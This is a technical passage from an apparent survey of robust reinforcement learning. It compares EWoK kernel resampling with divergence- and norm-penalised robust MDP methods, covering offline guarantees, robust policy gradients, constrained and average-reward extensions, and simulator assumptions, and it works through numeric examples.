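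The contamination adversary described earlier controls the next state with a fixed probability R, so the best policy is again that of an ordinary MDP with a smaller discount factor, γ(1−R). This makes the agent more short-sighted, which helps it avoid long, fragile plans such as the corridor but doesn't help it choose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average.

### The KL cap as a penalty

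For a KL ball, the dual from the derivation of the worst kernel plays the role of the penalty formula:

min over the ball of E_P[v] = max over η ≥ 0 of [ −η ln E_P̄[ exp(−v/η) ] − ηβ ]

Only the nominal kernel appears on the right-hand side. With β = 0.335, the bracket is 3.55 at η = 2, 4.90 at η = 5 and 4.01 at η = 10. Its maximum is at η = 5, the temperature κ of the worst kernel. The exact penalty is γ(8 − 4.90).

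*Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives similar duals for three other kinds of set. For χ² balls, which limit the average squared relative change in the probabilities, the penalty reduces to √(β Var(v)) when the ball is small enough, where Var(v) is the variance of the next state's value under P̄. In the example, a χ² radius of 0.874 gives 4.90. Huang and colleagues warn that the variance formula needs extra conditions and that the general dual includes a positive part, which again prevents negative probabilities. Their Wasserstein sets limit how much probability moves, weighted by the distance it moves, so the adversary can reach states outside the simulator's range if they are close by.

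The KL dual is awkward to use because it has to be maximised over η. Each state-action pair has its own best η, which changes with v. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* that stochastic gradient methods can't reliably find this η, because the dual's gradients are unbounded.

### Charging the adversary instead

Yang and colleagues avoid the search by removing the limit on the KL divergence and making the adversary pay for it. The adversary can choose any kernel, but κ KL(P‖P̄) is added to the quantity it wants to minimise. For the next state's value this gives

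min over P of [ E_P[v] + κ KL(P‖P̄) ] = −κ ln E_P̄[ exp(−v/κ) ]

The right side is the soft minimum of v. It approaches the nominal expected value as κ grows, and the lowest possible next-state value as κ goes to zero. For large κ it is close to E_P̄[v] − Var(v)/(2κ), so the penalty is roughly proportional to the variance.

The kernel that attains the minimum is the exponentially tilted one, P̄(s') exp(−v(s')/κ) divided by its sum. A capped adversary with the same temperature picks the same kernel. Yet with κ = 5 the soft minimum is 6.58 and not 4.90. The difference is the charge. Under the tilted kernel the average next-state value is 4.90, and the adversary pays 5 × 0.335 = 1.68 for a divergence of 0.335. The soft minimum counts this payment as if the agent had received it. (It is also the threshold ω from the derivation of the worst kernel.)

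The figure of 6.58 is therefore not what the agent can expect under the adversary's kernel. Rearranging the definition shows what it does guarantee. For every kernel P,

E_P[v] ≥ 6.58 − 5 KL(P‖P̄)

A kernel at a divergence of 0.1 gives a value of at least 6.08, and one at 0.335 gives at least 4.90. The penalised value provides such a lower bound for every radius at once, whereas the capped value is a guarantee for only one radius. The penalised bound is usually loose. At a divergence of 0.072, for example, it is 6.22, while the true worst case is 6.64.

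The divergence penalty is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If all values double to 20, 10 and 0, the soft minimum with κ = 5 is 9.83 instead of twice 6.58. Doubling the rewards makes the same penalty per unit of divergence smaller relative to the damage, so κ has to change with them. A cap β has no units and needs no adjustment.

### Matching a charge to a cap

Yang and colleagues prove that, for a given distribution of starting states, every cap β has a corresponding penalty that gives the same optimal value, and every penalty has a corresponding cap. Tang, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization*, cite this as showing that the two problems have equivalent robust policies. But the theorem only equates the optimal values for that starting distribution, and a small example shows that the policies can differ.

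Suppose the first action is the gamble over A, B and C, and the second leads to a value of 8 or 6 with equal probability. The actions' nominal values are 8 and 7, respectively.

| Adversary | First action | Second action | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL charge, κ = 5 | 6.58 | 6.90 | Second |
| KL cap, β = 0.048 | 6.90 | 6.69 | First |

Both problems have an optimal value of 6.90, but their optimal actions differ. Under a charge, the penalty grows roughly with the variance, so it is small for small gambles and large for large ones. Under a cap, it grows with the standard deviation. A charge can match a cap exactly for a single pair, but different pairs need different κ. Tang and colleagues find matching policies in their simulated tasks when they tune the charge, so the two methods may often agree in practice.

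The penalty has another advantage besides removing the search. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier convergence proofs for policy gradient on robust MDPs are wrong for general uncertainty sets. In its two-kernel counterexample, policy gradient can get stuck at a policy with a cost of 0.505 when another policy has a cost of 0.1. The paper proves that every stationary point is optimal if each policy has a unique worst kernel, and lists regularised robust MDPs among the cases that meet this condition. A strictly convex penalty rules out ties between kernels, whereas a plain minimum over a set can have them. Whether every stationary point is optimal for s-rectangular sets in general is still an open question.

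### Robust regularised MDPs

A decision process in which the adversary pays for its changes goes by several names. Yang and colleagues call it a penalised robust MDP. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, call it a soft robust MDP, and Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, a robust φ-regularised MDP. In each case the adversary minimises

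E [ Σ_t γᵗ ( r(s_t,a_t) + γλ D(P‖P̄) ) ]

where D is an f-divergence at the current state-action pair and λ is its price. The f-divergences are a family that includes KL, total variation and χ². With KL, λ is the temperature κ. The adversary acts separately at each pair, so some deterministic policy is optimal, and the penalised update is a contraction with factor γ.

Total variation gives the simplest formula. The adversary incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of probability it moves to the lowest-value next state, so it only moves probability from states whose value is more than λ above the lowest. The result is the average of the next-state values under the nominal probabilities, with each value clipped at λ above the lowest. With λ = 6, the values 10, 5 and 0 become 6, 5 and 0, and the target is 5.2.

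For any f-divergence, the target depends only on the nominal kernel, so an agent can learn it offline from a fixed log of nominal transitions. One obstacle is that the soft minimum is the logarithm of an average. Applying −κ ln exp(−v/κ) to a single observed next state returns that state's value, so averaging these targets gives the nominal value of 8, with no robustness.

Zhang and colleagues solve this with robust fitted-Z iteration (RFZI). The algorithm fits a function Z(s,a) to the average of exp(−v(s')/κ), which can be estimated without bias from single observations, and then takes the logarithm. In the example, Z is 0.268, and −5 ln 0.268 recovers 6.58.

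For a general f-divergence, the target still involves a search over one number, g. Panaganti and colleagues start from the general dual

max over g of [ g − λ E_P̄[ φ*( (g − v)/λ ) ] ]

where φ* is the convex conjugate of the function that defines the divergence. Solving for g separately at every pair would be infeasible in a large state space. Their method, robust φ-regularised fitted Q-iteration (RPQ), therefore trains a function g(s,a) to predict the best g for each pair, then fits Q to the resulting targets, and repeats. Both steps use averages over recorded transitions and don't estimate the kernel.

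### What the offline guarantees require

The guarantees for both algorithms require data from more situations than an ordinary agent would meet. RPQ's log has to cover every state-action pair that any policy could visit under any kernel within a divergence of 1/(λ(1−γ)) of P̄. The adversary never chooses a larger divergence because the penalty would exceed 1/(1−γ), the most that any change can lower the value when rewards are between 0 and 1. With λ = 5 and γ = 0.95, the limit is 4. This is above the largest useful KL radius in the three-state example, 2.30, so in practice the log may have to cover anything the adversary can make happen.

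With enough coverage, the part of the error that comes from limited data shrinks as 1/√N for N recorded transitions, so halving it takes four times as many. The size of the constant is a serious problem for KL charges. RFZI's bound contains the factor

κ exp( 1/(κ(1−γ)) )

With γ = 0.95, this reaches its minimum of about 54 at κ = 20 and is about 5 × 10⁸ at κ = 1. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the exponential is an artefact of the proof, but they cite a result in a similar setting that suggests it is fundamental. In return, RFZI doesn't have to learn g, so it needs no assumption about how well a network can represent g.

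Two approaches relax the coverage requirement. Panaganti and colleagues let the agent add its own interactions with the nominal environment to the log. For total variation, the log then only has to cover what the best robust policy visits under P̄. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* studies agents that collect all their data themselves, both when changes in the transitions are capped and when they are penalised.

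 The 2025 paper keeps the two problems separate, with a radius as the robustness setting for one and a price for the other.

Tang and colleagues instead restrict the adversary. They assume that every transition distribution is a mixture of d basic distributions, with known weights that depend on the state and action. The adversary changes the basic distributions and incurs a penalty for each change in proportion to that distribution's weight. One change therefore affects many state-action pairs consistently, which rules out some of the unrealistic kernels that an sa-rectangular adversary can choose. Their error bound depends on how well the data covers the pairs that the best robust policy visits under the adversary's kernels, and they prove a lower bound with the same dependence.

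### When the two approaches share a fixed point

Take a fixed policy π. Kernel estimation with exact values settles at a value function v and a kernel P, where P is the adversary's response to v and

v(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ E_P[v] ]

Regularisation settles at a v that satisfies

v(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ E_P̄[v] ] − Ω(s)

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the same v solves both exactly when, in every state,

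Ω(s) = γ Σ_a π(a|s) ( E_P̄[v] − E_P[v] )

The penalty must equal the discounted drop in expected next-state value that the estimated kernel causes. If P is also the worst kernel in a rectangular set, the shared v is the robust value of the policy. The condition only has to hold at the fixed point, so the two methods can produce different intermediate values and still reach the same v.

| Adversary | P(A), P(B), P(C) | Regularised target | Average value under the kernel |
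| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean ball, β = 0.438 | 0.39, 0.20, 0.41 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| Contamination, R = 0.387 | 0.43, 0.12, 0.45 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| KL cap, β = 0.335 | 0.35, 0.27, 0.37 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| KL charge, κ = 5 | 0.35, 0.27, 0.37 | 6.58 | 4.90 |
| R², α = 0.438 | 0.31, 0.00, 0.10 | 3.10 | Not a distribution |

In the first three rows, an agent that trains on samples from the kernel and one that subtracts the penalty have the same target. For the Euclidean ball, Kumar and colleagues give the kernel explicitly as P̄ minus the radius times the vector (v − w)/sp_2(v), which is the same for every state-action pair.

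Sampling from the tilted kernel matches the KL-penalised value only if the agent also adds the adversary's penalty, γκ KL(P‖P̄), to its rewards. EWoK doesn't add this term, so with unlimited samples and a constant κ, its fixed point is a robust value with the KL divergence capped at a different radius for each state-action pair. EWoK and soft-minimum regularisation therefore solve different problems even at the same temperature.

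No kernel can reproduce the R² target in general. Zhang and colleagues use a classical theorem about risk measures that explains why. A target comes from an adversary who chooses among genuine probability distributions, possibly at a price, exactly when it has three properties:

1. Raising any next state's value never lowers the target.
2. Adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the target.
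3. The target is concave in the values.

The R² target fails the second condition, as the shift by 100 showed. The spread target always meets the second and third conditions, but it fails the first wherever its worst kernel would contain a negative probability.

When the policy is also being learned, the kernel estimate must be updated as the policy changes. For sa-rectangular sets, both approaches have the same optimal values, and acting greedily on the robust action values gives an optimal policy. For s-rectangular sets, both approaches give each policy the same value, but the best policy may have to be stochastic. The regularised update accounts for this through the factor ‖π_s‖_q, whereas an ordinary algorithm that fully optimises against the current kernel can converge to a deterministic policy and lose the guarantee.

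## Using each approach with existing learning algorithms

Wang and colleagues say that EWoK can run on top of any non-robust learner, whereas regularised methods are tied to particular algorithms. Their objection to regularised methods is weak for Q-learning, where the penalty adds one term to the update. It is stronger for policy gradients, where the penalty also requires a correction that is hard to estimate from samples. Their claim that EWoK works with any learner is also too strong, because EWoK needs value estimates and not every learner produces them.

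### Q-learning with a penalty

After each step, Q-learning moves its table entry Q(s,a) a little towards r + γ max_b Q(s',b). To add EWoK, we only change where s' comes from. The resampler uses max_b Q(sⁱ,b) as the value of each candidate next state.

R² Q-learning, from Derman and colleagues, takes s' from the nominal kernel and changes the target to

r + γ max_b Q(s',b) − α_r − γα ‖v‖

Here v(s) = max_b Q(s,b), and α_r and α are the radii of the uncertainty sets for rewards and transitions. The penalty doesn't depend on which next state the simulator returns, so a single observed s' gives an unbiased estimate of the target for the current table. Derman and colleagues prove that the table converges to the robust action values for sa-rectangular sets, under the usual conditions that the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

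Computing ‖v‖ requires the value of every state, including states unrelated to the current step. If v is stored in a table, this takes at most S extra operations per update. Storing the sum of squares reduces that number, since each update changes only one entry of v. But if the states are camera images, there is no list of states to sum over.

Derman and colleagues therefore estimate the norm from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which the learner draws random batches. They sum the squared values over the states in a batch and mix the result with the previous estimate:

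new ‖v‖² = ρ × old ‖v‖² + (1−ρ) × Σ_{s in batch} v(s)²

The weight ρ sets the amount of smoothing. In a comparison with the exact norm on a small grid, more stable estimates converged more slowly. The penalty was then added to Double DQN, a deep version of Q-learning in which one network picks the next action and another evaluates it. The same two networks supply v(s) for the batch, so each update needs only one extra number.

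That number isn't quite the norm in the theorem, because a sum over a batch grows with the batch size. If all values are around 100, γ = 0.99 and α = 10⁻⁴, the radius in their deep-learning experiments, the penalty is about 0.08 with a batch of 64 states and 0.16 with a batch of 256, in the same environment. Averaging over the batch removes this dependence, but the theorem's norm sums over all states, so the same α then describes a different uncertainty set. In practice, α is a setting to tune, much like EWoK's temperature.

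### What a policy gradient needs

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. They rely on a standard theorem:

∇J = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s)

Here d is the occupancy measure, this time scaled to sum to 1/(1−γ), so that d(s) counts discounted visits to s. The learner doesn't have to compute d, because the states it visits while acting in the environment appear in its data in roughly the right proportions.

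If only the rewards are uncertain, a policy-gradient algorithm can still use the states visited under the nominal model, because the transitions haven't changed. For a Euclidean ball of reward changes, Derman and colleagues show that the robust gradient replaces Q(s,a) with the regularised action value minus α_r π(a|s)/‖π_s‖. Penalties on the policy alone are therefore easy to add to existing algorithms.

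With uncertain transitions, the robust return is a minimum over kernels. When the worst kernel is unique, a small change in the policy changes this minimum at the same rate as if that kernel had stayed fixed. The gradient therefore has the same form as before, but both d and Q must come from the worst kernel. A value penalty can provide the robust Q, but it can't change which states the agent visits, because the data still come from the nominal kernel.

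### A worst kernel of rank one

For norm balls, we can calculate how the visits would change. Hölder's inequality, which gave the spread penalty, holds with equality when the size of each entry of the perturbation is proportional to |v(s') − w|^(q−1), with the opposite sign to v(s') − w. Here w is again the constant closest to v, and setting the derivative of ‖v − w‖_q to zero gives exactly the condition that these entries sum to zero. The Euclidean worst kernel from the previous section therefore generalises to

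P(s'|s,a) = P̄(s'|s,a) − β_sa u(s')

u(s') = sign(v(s') − w) × ( |v(s') − w| / sp_q(v) )^(q−1)

The vector u is a balanced version of the value function. Its entries are positive for high-value states, negative for low-value ones, and sum to zero, and its p-norm is 1. In the three-state example with a Euclidean ball, u is 0.71 for A, 0 for B and −0.71 for C.

The same u applies at every state and action, and only the radius β_sa varies. After averaging over the policy's actions, the change from P̄ to P is a matrix with entries −β_π(s)u(s'), where β_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)β_sa. Every row is a multiple of u, so the matrix has rank one. It can be described by β_π and u, which have S entries each, instead of the S² entries needed for a general change to the averaged kernel.

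For s-rectangular sets, Kumar and colleagues show that the adversary multiplies the shared radius β_s by (π(a|s)/‖π_s‖_q)^(q−1) for each action, so it changes the transitions most after the actions the policy favours. With a Euclidean ball and action probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31, the factors are 0.91 and 0.41. The averaged change still has rank one, with β_π(s) = β_s‖π_s‖_q.

### The robust policy gradient

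The robust action values Q(s,a) are the spread-penalised targets from the previous section, computed with radius β_sa and v(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)Q(s,a). In the s-rectangular case, the radius is β_s times the factor above.

To find the gradient, we differentiate this value function with respect to the policy's parameters. Write g(s) for Σ_a Q(s,a)∇π(a|s), and P̄_π for the nominal kernel averaged over the policy's actions. The derivative of the spread with respect to v is u, which gives

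∇v(s) = g(s) + γ Σ_s' P̄_π(s'|s) ∇v(s') − γβ_π(s) Σ_s' u(s') ∇v(s')

Derman and colleagues reached a similar point for the R² penalty and left the problem open, because the gradient of the penalty requires the gradient of the value and vice versa. For norm balls, the problem is easier than it looks. The last sum is the same in every state, so there is only one unknown per policy parameter. Call it x. Let d̄ be the nominal occupancy, let d_u be what we get by putting u in place of the starting distribution, and let ⟨d,β⟩ stand for Σ_s d(s)β_π(s). Then:

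1. Weighting the equation for ∇v by u and solving forward in time gives x = Σ_s d_u(s)g(s) − γx⟨d_u,β⟩.
2. Rearranging gives x = Σ_s d_u(s)g(s) / (1 + γ⟨d_u,β⟩).
3. Weighting by the real starting distribution instead gives ∇J = Σ_s d̄(s)g(s) − γx⟨d̄,β⟩.

Substituting x into the last line gives the robust policy gradient of Kumar and colleagues, who derive it from a formula for inverting a matrix after a rank-one change:

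∇J = Σ_s [ d̄(s) − c(s) ] Σ_a Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s)

c(s) = d_u(s) × γ⟨d̄,β⟩ / (1 + γ⟨d_u,β⟩)

Adding the correction c to the nominal occupancy (the expected discounted visits to each state) gives the occupancy under the worst kernel. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and, whatever it does, moves to the good state with probability 0.8 and to a bad state with probability 0.2 at each step. The adversary can shift 0.1 of the probability from the good state to the bad one, and γ = 0.9. The nominal occupancy is 8.2 for the good state and 1.8 for the bad one. The correction is −0.9 for the good state and 0.9 for the bad one, which gives 7.3 and 2.7, the occupancy under probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Without the correction, the bad state would get only two thirds of the weight it should have.

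### Why the correction is hard to sample

When the nominal kernel is known, computing c takes about as much work as computing an ordinary occupancy. Kumar and colleagues test their method on randomly generated models, whose kernels are known. Estimating c from samples alone is harder, because u has negative entries and a simulator cannot start an episode with negative probability.

One workaround is to start some episodes in high-value states and others in low-value states, then subtract the visit counts. In the two-state example, an agent visits the good state 8.2 times on average if it starts there and 7.2 times if it starts in the bad state. With γ = 0.99, the counts are 80.2 and 79.2. The difference is still 1, so the learner has to estimate a small difference between two large, noisy numbers. The method also requires being able to start episodes in any chosen state, and u changes whenever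 the value function does.

Kumar and colleagues say it is unclear how to get an unbiased estimate without a model. They suggest importance sampling, which reweights existing data, but warn that this would require controlling both bias and variance.

The correction doesn't always matter. If the policy is a table with separate parameters for each state, the occupancy only scales the update in that state. The natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient, removes even this effect. Its update multiplies π(a|s) by a factor proportional to exp(ηQ(s,a)/(1−γ)), where η is the step size, so it requires only the robust action values. With a neural network, however, an update for one state also changes the policy in others. The occupancy then determines how much weight each state gets, and using the nominal occupancy can lead to a different policy.

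A new uncertainty set can also require a new derivation. For a KL uncertainty set, the worst-case kernel is found by multiplying each nominal probability by a factor, so its difference from the nominal kernel depends on P̄(·|s,a) and generally doesn't have rank one. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether their gradient extends to f-divergences such as KL.

### Acting inside the worst kernel

EWoK avoids the correction because the agent continues from the resampled state. In the two-state example, a simulator running the worst kernel sends the agent to the bad state 30% of the time, so the occupancy of 2.7 appears in the data without any calculation. The ordinary policy gradient is correct for any fixed kernel, whatever the shape of the uncertainty set. If that kernel is also the worst one for the current policy, the ordinary gradient is the gradient of the robust return.

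The kernel only has to stay fixed while the agent collects a batch and computes the update. PPO learns from recently collected episodes, so it can meet this condition if the resampler uses a frozen copy of the value function. An algorithm with a replay buffer also learns from older transitions, which the resampler selected using earlier value estimates.

Some methods that resample next states lack this advantage. The total-variation rule described earlier replaces s' only in the update target, and the agent continues from the real next state. This works for Q-learning, which can learn from data collected in other ways. A policy-gradient learner using the same rule would still visit states according to the nominal kernel, so it would need an occupancy correction too.

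### The value estimate EWoK requires

Wang and colleagues ran EWoK with Q-learning, Double DQN, PPO, Soft Actor-Critic and TD3. For the deep versions, they followed existing implementations and took most of the settings from them. This is good evidence that EWoK is easy to combine with different learners, for both discrete and continuous actions.

All five of these algorithms estimate values, which the resampler needs to rank the candidates. PPO already learns v(s). Soft Actor-Critic and TD3 learn Q(s,a), so the program has to compute a state value from it using the policy's actions. Soft Actor-Critic's values also include the entropy bonus, so unless the program removes it, the resampler ranks states higher when the policy acts more randomly in them.

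Some learners have no value function. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, uses only the returns of completed episodes. Evolution strategies perturb the policy's parameters and keep the changes that score well. Using EWoK with either would require training a separate value network on the resampled transitions, which would remove much of the simplicity that makes these methods attractive.

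The temperature κ also depends on the learning algorithm, because implementations may rescale rewards or use different discount factors. For the same pole-balancing task, Wang and colleagues set κ to 0.1 with Double DQN and 0.2 with PPO.

### Adding a constraint

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises one return while keeping another, such as a safety score, above a threshold. A common method multiplies the second reward by a weight λ, adds it to the first, and trains an ordinary learning algorithm on the sum. It then adjusts λ until the policy meets the constraint.

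In the robust version, each return has its own worst case, and this breaks the method. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why. The agent earns the main reward in a first state and the constraint reward in a second state, which always leads back to the first. In the first state, one action keeps the agent there. The other keeps it there with probability p and otherwise moves it to the second state. The adversary picks p between 0.25 and 0.75.

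The worst p is 0.25 for the main return, because the agent leaves the first state more often, and 0.75 for the constraint return. With γ = 0.5, always taking the uncertain action guarantees a main return of 1.45 and a constraint return of 0.22, which add up to 1.68 before rounding. But with λ = 1, the summed reward is 1 in both states, so a robust learner trained on the sum would calculate a worst case of 2. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make this point generally in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, and conclude that standard robust value iteration can't be applied to the combined value.

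Calculating the two worst cases separately doesn't fix the problem with the multiplier λ. In this example, a policy that guarantees a constraint return of V guarantees a main return of (2 − V)/(1 + V). This curve is convex, so for any λ, one of the two deterministic policies has the highest total. If the threshold is 0.1, the best policy takes the uncertain action 42% of the time and guarantees a main return of 1.73, but no λ selects it. Ma and colleagues prove that such duality gaps can occur in robust constrained problems, though they note that a method based on multipliers might still converge.

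EWoK has the same problem. With one value function, it simulates only one of the two kernels, so an ordinary constrained learner would measure at least one return under the wrong kernel. The program would need separate runs for the reward and the constraint, each with its own value estimate. "Any non-robust algorithm" must therefore mean any algorithm that optimises a single return.

### What researchers had to derive again

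Robust evaluation carries over to constrained problems quite easily. Ma and colleagues treat the evaluation step as an interchangeable component, and when the uncertainty set is a norm ball, they reuse Kumar and colleagues' penalty for each return. Adapting the policy update takes much more work. Ma and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Russel and Petrik that put robust values into the ordinary policy gradient. Its updates were not gradients of the robust return, so it had no convergence guarantee.

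The replacement method by Ma and colleagues doesn't use Lagrange multipliers. At each step, it evaluates every return under that return's own worst case. If a constrained return falls too far below its threshold, the update improves that return. Otherwise, if the main return is below the best level reached so far, the update improves it, and if not, the method records a new best. Public review revealed a mistake in the first version of their convergence theorem. The corrected error bound has an extra term proportional to the size of the uncertainty set, and more training doesn't remove it. They acknowledge that a policy trained only on the nominal kernel has an error bound with a similar term, so the theorem alone doesn't establish an advantage over non-robust training.

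Ganguly and colleagues instead minimise the larger of the worst-case cost divided by λ and the largest worst-case constraint violation. The return that determines the update can change from one step to the next, so the usual convergence proof doesn't apply. Their new proof assumes that γP(s'|s,a) is at most b P̄(s'|s,a) for some b below 1. With γ = 0.99, this means the adversary can't raise any probability by more than about 1%. In the three-state example, it could raise the probability of C only from 0.1 to 0.101. They didn't enforce this condition in their experiments, so the theorem may cover only much milder disturbances than the ones they tested.

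For large state spaces, they use a different penalty. Suppose the value estimate is a weighted sum of features of the state, and the adversary can shift the average features of the next state by a Euclidean distance of at most ρ. The adversary can then lower the expected value of the next state by at most ρ times the length of the weight vector, leaving out the weight on the constant feature. (For costs, the adversary raises the expected value instead.) This penalty doesn't require estimating a norm over all states. Leaving out the constant feature's weight also fixes the flaw in the R² norm, because adding the same amount to every value no longer changes the penalty.

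Their neural-network version penalises all the network's weights except the final bias, and this penalty no longer has a connection to an uncertainty set. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and set negative ones to zero, doubling the weights and biases of one layer and halving the next layer's weights leaves every output unchanged. The penalty generally changes even though the value function is the same.

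### Average reward

Some tasks have no natural end or discount, so the aim is to maximise the average reward per step, g. In place of v, the learner estimates relative values h(s), which measure how much better it is to start in one state than in another. For a fixed policy, the robust equation is

g + h(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + min over P in U_sa of Σ_s' P(s') h(s') ]

Adding a constant to h changes nothing in this equation, so the R² penalty α‖h‖ has no definite value, but the spread penalty does. In the two-state example, suppose the good state pays 1 per step and the bad state pays 0. The nominal average is 0.8, the relative values differ by 1, and the spread penalty is 0.1. Subtracting it gives 0.7, the average under the worst kernel.

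EWoK's resampling step also carries over, since its weights don't change when we add a constant to every value. But it has to run on top of a learner that estimates h, and its convergence theorem no longer implies convergence, because the factor γⁿ in the error bound doesn't shrink when γ = 1. A new proof would need another basis for convergence, such as an assumption that the effect of the agent's starting state fades quickly under every kernel in the set. The regularised update has the same problem, because its contraction factor was also γ.

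## What each approach assumes about the simulator and the disturbance

EWoK places few demands on the learning algorithm, but it needs a simulator that can supply several different next states from the same state and action. Regularised methods can learn from one next state per step, but the simplest penalties can imply negative transition probabilities. Both approaches usually assume that the adversary acts separately in each state, whereas a physical change such as a heavier pole affects every transition at once.

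### Several next states from one starting point

For each draw, the program has to save the simulator's state, apply the action, record the result and restore the saved state. Wang and colleagues used 10 draws per step on a simulated walking robot, so a million training steps take ten million simulator steps. They used 15 draws per step on pole balancing, but the noise there is added after the physics step, so one physics step is enough for all 15. Restoring the state must not reset the random number generator, or every draw will be the same.

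Theoretical work often assumes a generative model, which lets the learner request a next state from any state and action at any time. EWoK assumes less, because it only has to return to the state it has just left. A physical robot can't undo a step and try it again, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

The penalised versions of Q-learning need one observed next state per update, so they can learn on the robot itself, or from a log of its past movements as long as the log covers the relevant states and actions.

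### What a learned model adds

A learned model removes the need to restore the simulator's state, because a program can sample from the model repeatedly. Wang and colleagues leave using EWoK with a learned model to future work. The agent in EWoK continues from the resampled state, so the model's errors can build up over an episode. Wang and colleagues suggest that EWoK might reduce this build-up, but they didn't test it.

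Huang and colleagues, who take the regularisation approach, fit a diffusion model (a network that generates samples by gradually removing noise) to a log of transitions. They then keep the model fixed and draw next states from it to compute robust targets. Their error bounds separate the model's error from the robustness radius, which is a deliberate allowance for changed dynamics. They don't claim that a ball of that radius around the learned model contains the true kernel.

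How strongly the two kinds of error interact depends on the uncertainty set. Suppose a model of the three-state example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 instead of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The nominal expected value rises from 8 to 8.5. With a Euclidean spread penalty, the target also rises by 0.5, because the penalty doesn't depend on the nominal probabilities. With KL reweighting at κ = 5, the expected value rises from 4.90 to 6.14, because the adversary multiplies the underestimated probability of C by a large factor. Fixing the KL radius at 0.335 instead of fixing κ reduces the error to about 0.9, which is still larger than the nominal error of 0.5.

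For total variation, we can account for model error by subtracting it from the radius. If the model is within distance ε of the true kernel at every state-action pair, the ball of radius β around the model contains the ball of radius β − ε around the true kernel. The model above is off by 0.05, so training with a radius of 0.2 protects against every change to the true kernel of up to 0.15.

Under a KL constraint, the adversary can only change the probabilities of outcomes that already have nonzero probability in the model. Suppose outcome C has a true probability of 10% and the model consists of the frequencies in 20 observations. There is a 12% chance that C never appeared, in which case the adversary cannot produce it at any KL radius. A network that outputs a normal distribution has the opposite problem, because it gives some probability to every state, including physically impossible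 ones, and the adversary can increase those probabilities.

### Which next states the adversary can reach

If the dynamics are deterministic, all N draws are the same state, each has weight 1/N, and resampling does nothing. KL regularisation fails in the same way, since the soft minimum of a single value is that value and its variance is zero. The limitation comes from the KL set, so replacing kernel estimation with a penalty doesn't remove it.

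Suppose an action always leads to A, and A, B and C are worth 10, 5 and 0. A KL or χ² adversary can't lower the expected value. A total-variation adversary with radius 0.2 can move a fifth of the probability to C, which lowers the expected value to 8. A Wasserstein set limits the probability moved times the distance it moves. If A, B and C lie in that order on a line, one unit apart, a radius of 0.5 allows half the probability to move to B or a quarter to C, and either lowers the expected value to 7.5.

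Wang and colleagues therefore add noise to all their test environments, which are otherwise deterministic. The amount of noise limits what the adversary can do. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and the value changes linearly with it. Multiplying the normal density by an exponential shifts its mean and leaves its spread unchanged, and a shift of size m has a KL divergence of m²/(2σ²). A radius of β therefore allows a shift of

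m = σ √(2β)

In pole balancing, the noise on the cart's position has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a radius of 0.335 allows a shift of only about 0.008, or half that if the standard deviation is halved.

The number of draws also limits the shift. On average, the worst of ten normal draws lies 1.54 standard deviations from the mean. On the walking tasks, the noise acts on the robot's six action components with a standard deviation of 0.2, so EWoK can shift the noise's average by at most 0.31 in any one direction. That is about enough to imitate a constant push of 0.3 on one component, the largest shift in the tests. If EWoK spreads the shift equally over all six components, each shifts by only about 0.13.

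The type of noise matters as much as its size. In pole balancing, the noise moves the cart but leaves the velocities unchanged. A heavier pole changes the velocities, so the new kernel produces next states that the training environment never does, which makes its KL divergence from the nominal kernel infinite. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their physical perturbations don't fit the KL assumption and include them to test EWoK beyond its theory. Any robustness to a heavier pole is an empirical finding that the convergence theorem doesn't explain.

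### When the penalty implies negative probabilities

Norm balls can include kernels that reach new states, but a learner that uses the spread penalty usually omits the constraint that probabilities can't be negative. In the three-state example, a Euclidean radius of β moves 0.71β of the probability from A to C. State A starts with 0.7, so its probability becomes negative once β exceeds 0.99. When β exceeds 1.13, the penalty is more than 8 and the target falls below 0, the value of the worst state. No valid kernel can produce such a target, because an average is never lower than the smallest value in it.

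These radii are large, but in an environment with many states the problem can start at any positive radius. If we add a state D, worth 10, that this action never leads to, the Euclidean perturbation pushes D's probability below zero, because it lowers the probability of every state with an above-average value. With β = 0.438, D's probability becomes −0.20 and the target falls from 4.90 to 4.37, although no valid kernel in the ball gives less than 4.90. Restricting the perturbation to states that the action can reach, as described earlier, solves this particular problem.

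The excess also accumulates over time. Suppose an environment has only the states A, B and C, no reward is negative, and the radius is 0.1 at every state-action pair. With γ = 0.99, the penalty lowers every value by 0.99 × 0.1 × 7.07/0.01, or about 70. The "robust" values are −60, −65 and −70, though no policy can earn less than zero under any dynamics.

Kumar and colleagues nevertheless consider the unconstrained ball appropriate for model-free learning. Enforcing the constraint would require the nominal probabilities, which a model-free learner doesn't estimate. This mistake can't occur with resampling, because it only selects among next states that the simulator has produced.

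### Choosing the radius

Huang and colleagues warn that equal radii under different distances may not describe comparable disturbances. The table compares the radii needed in the three-state example. A, B and C are again one unit apart for the Wasserstein set, and the Euclidean set includes only valid kernels.

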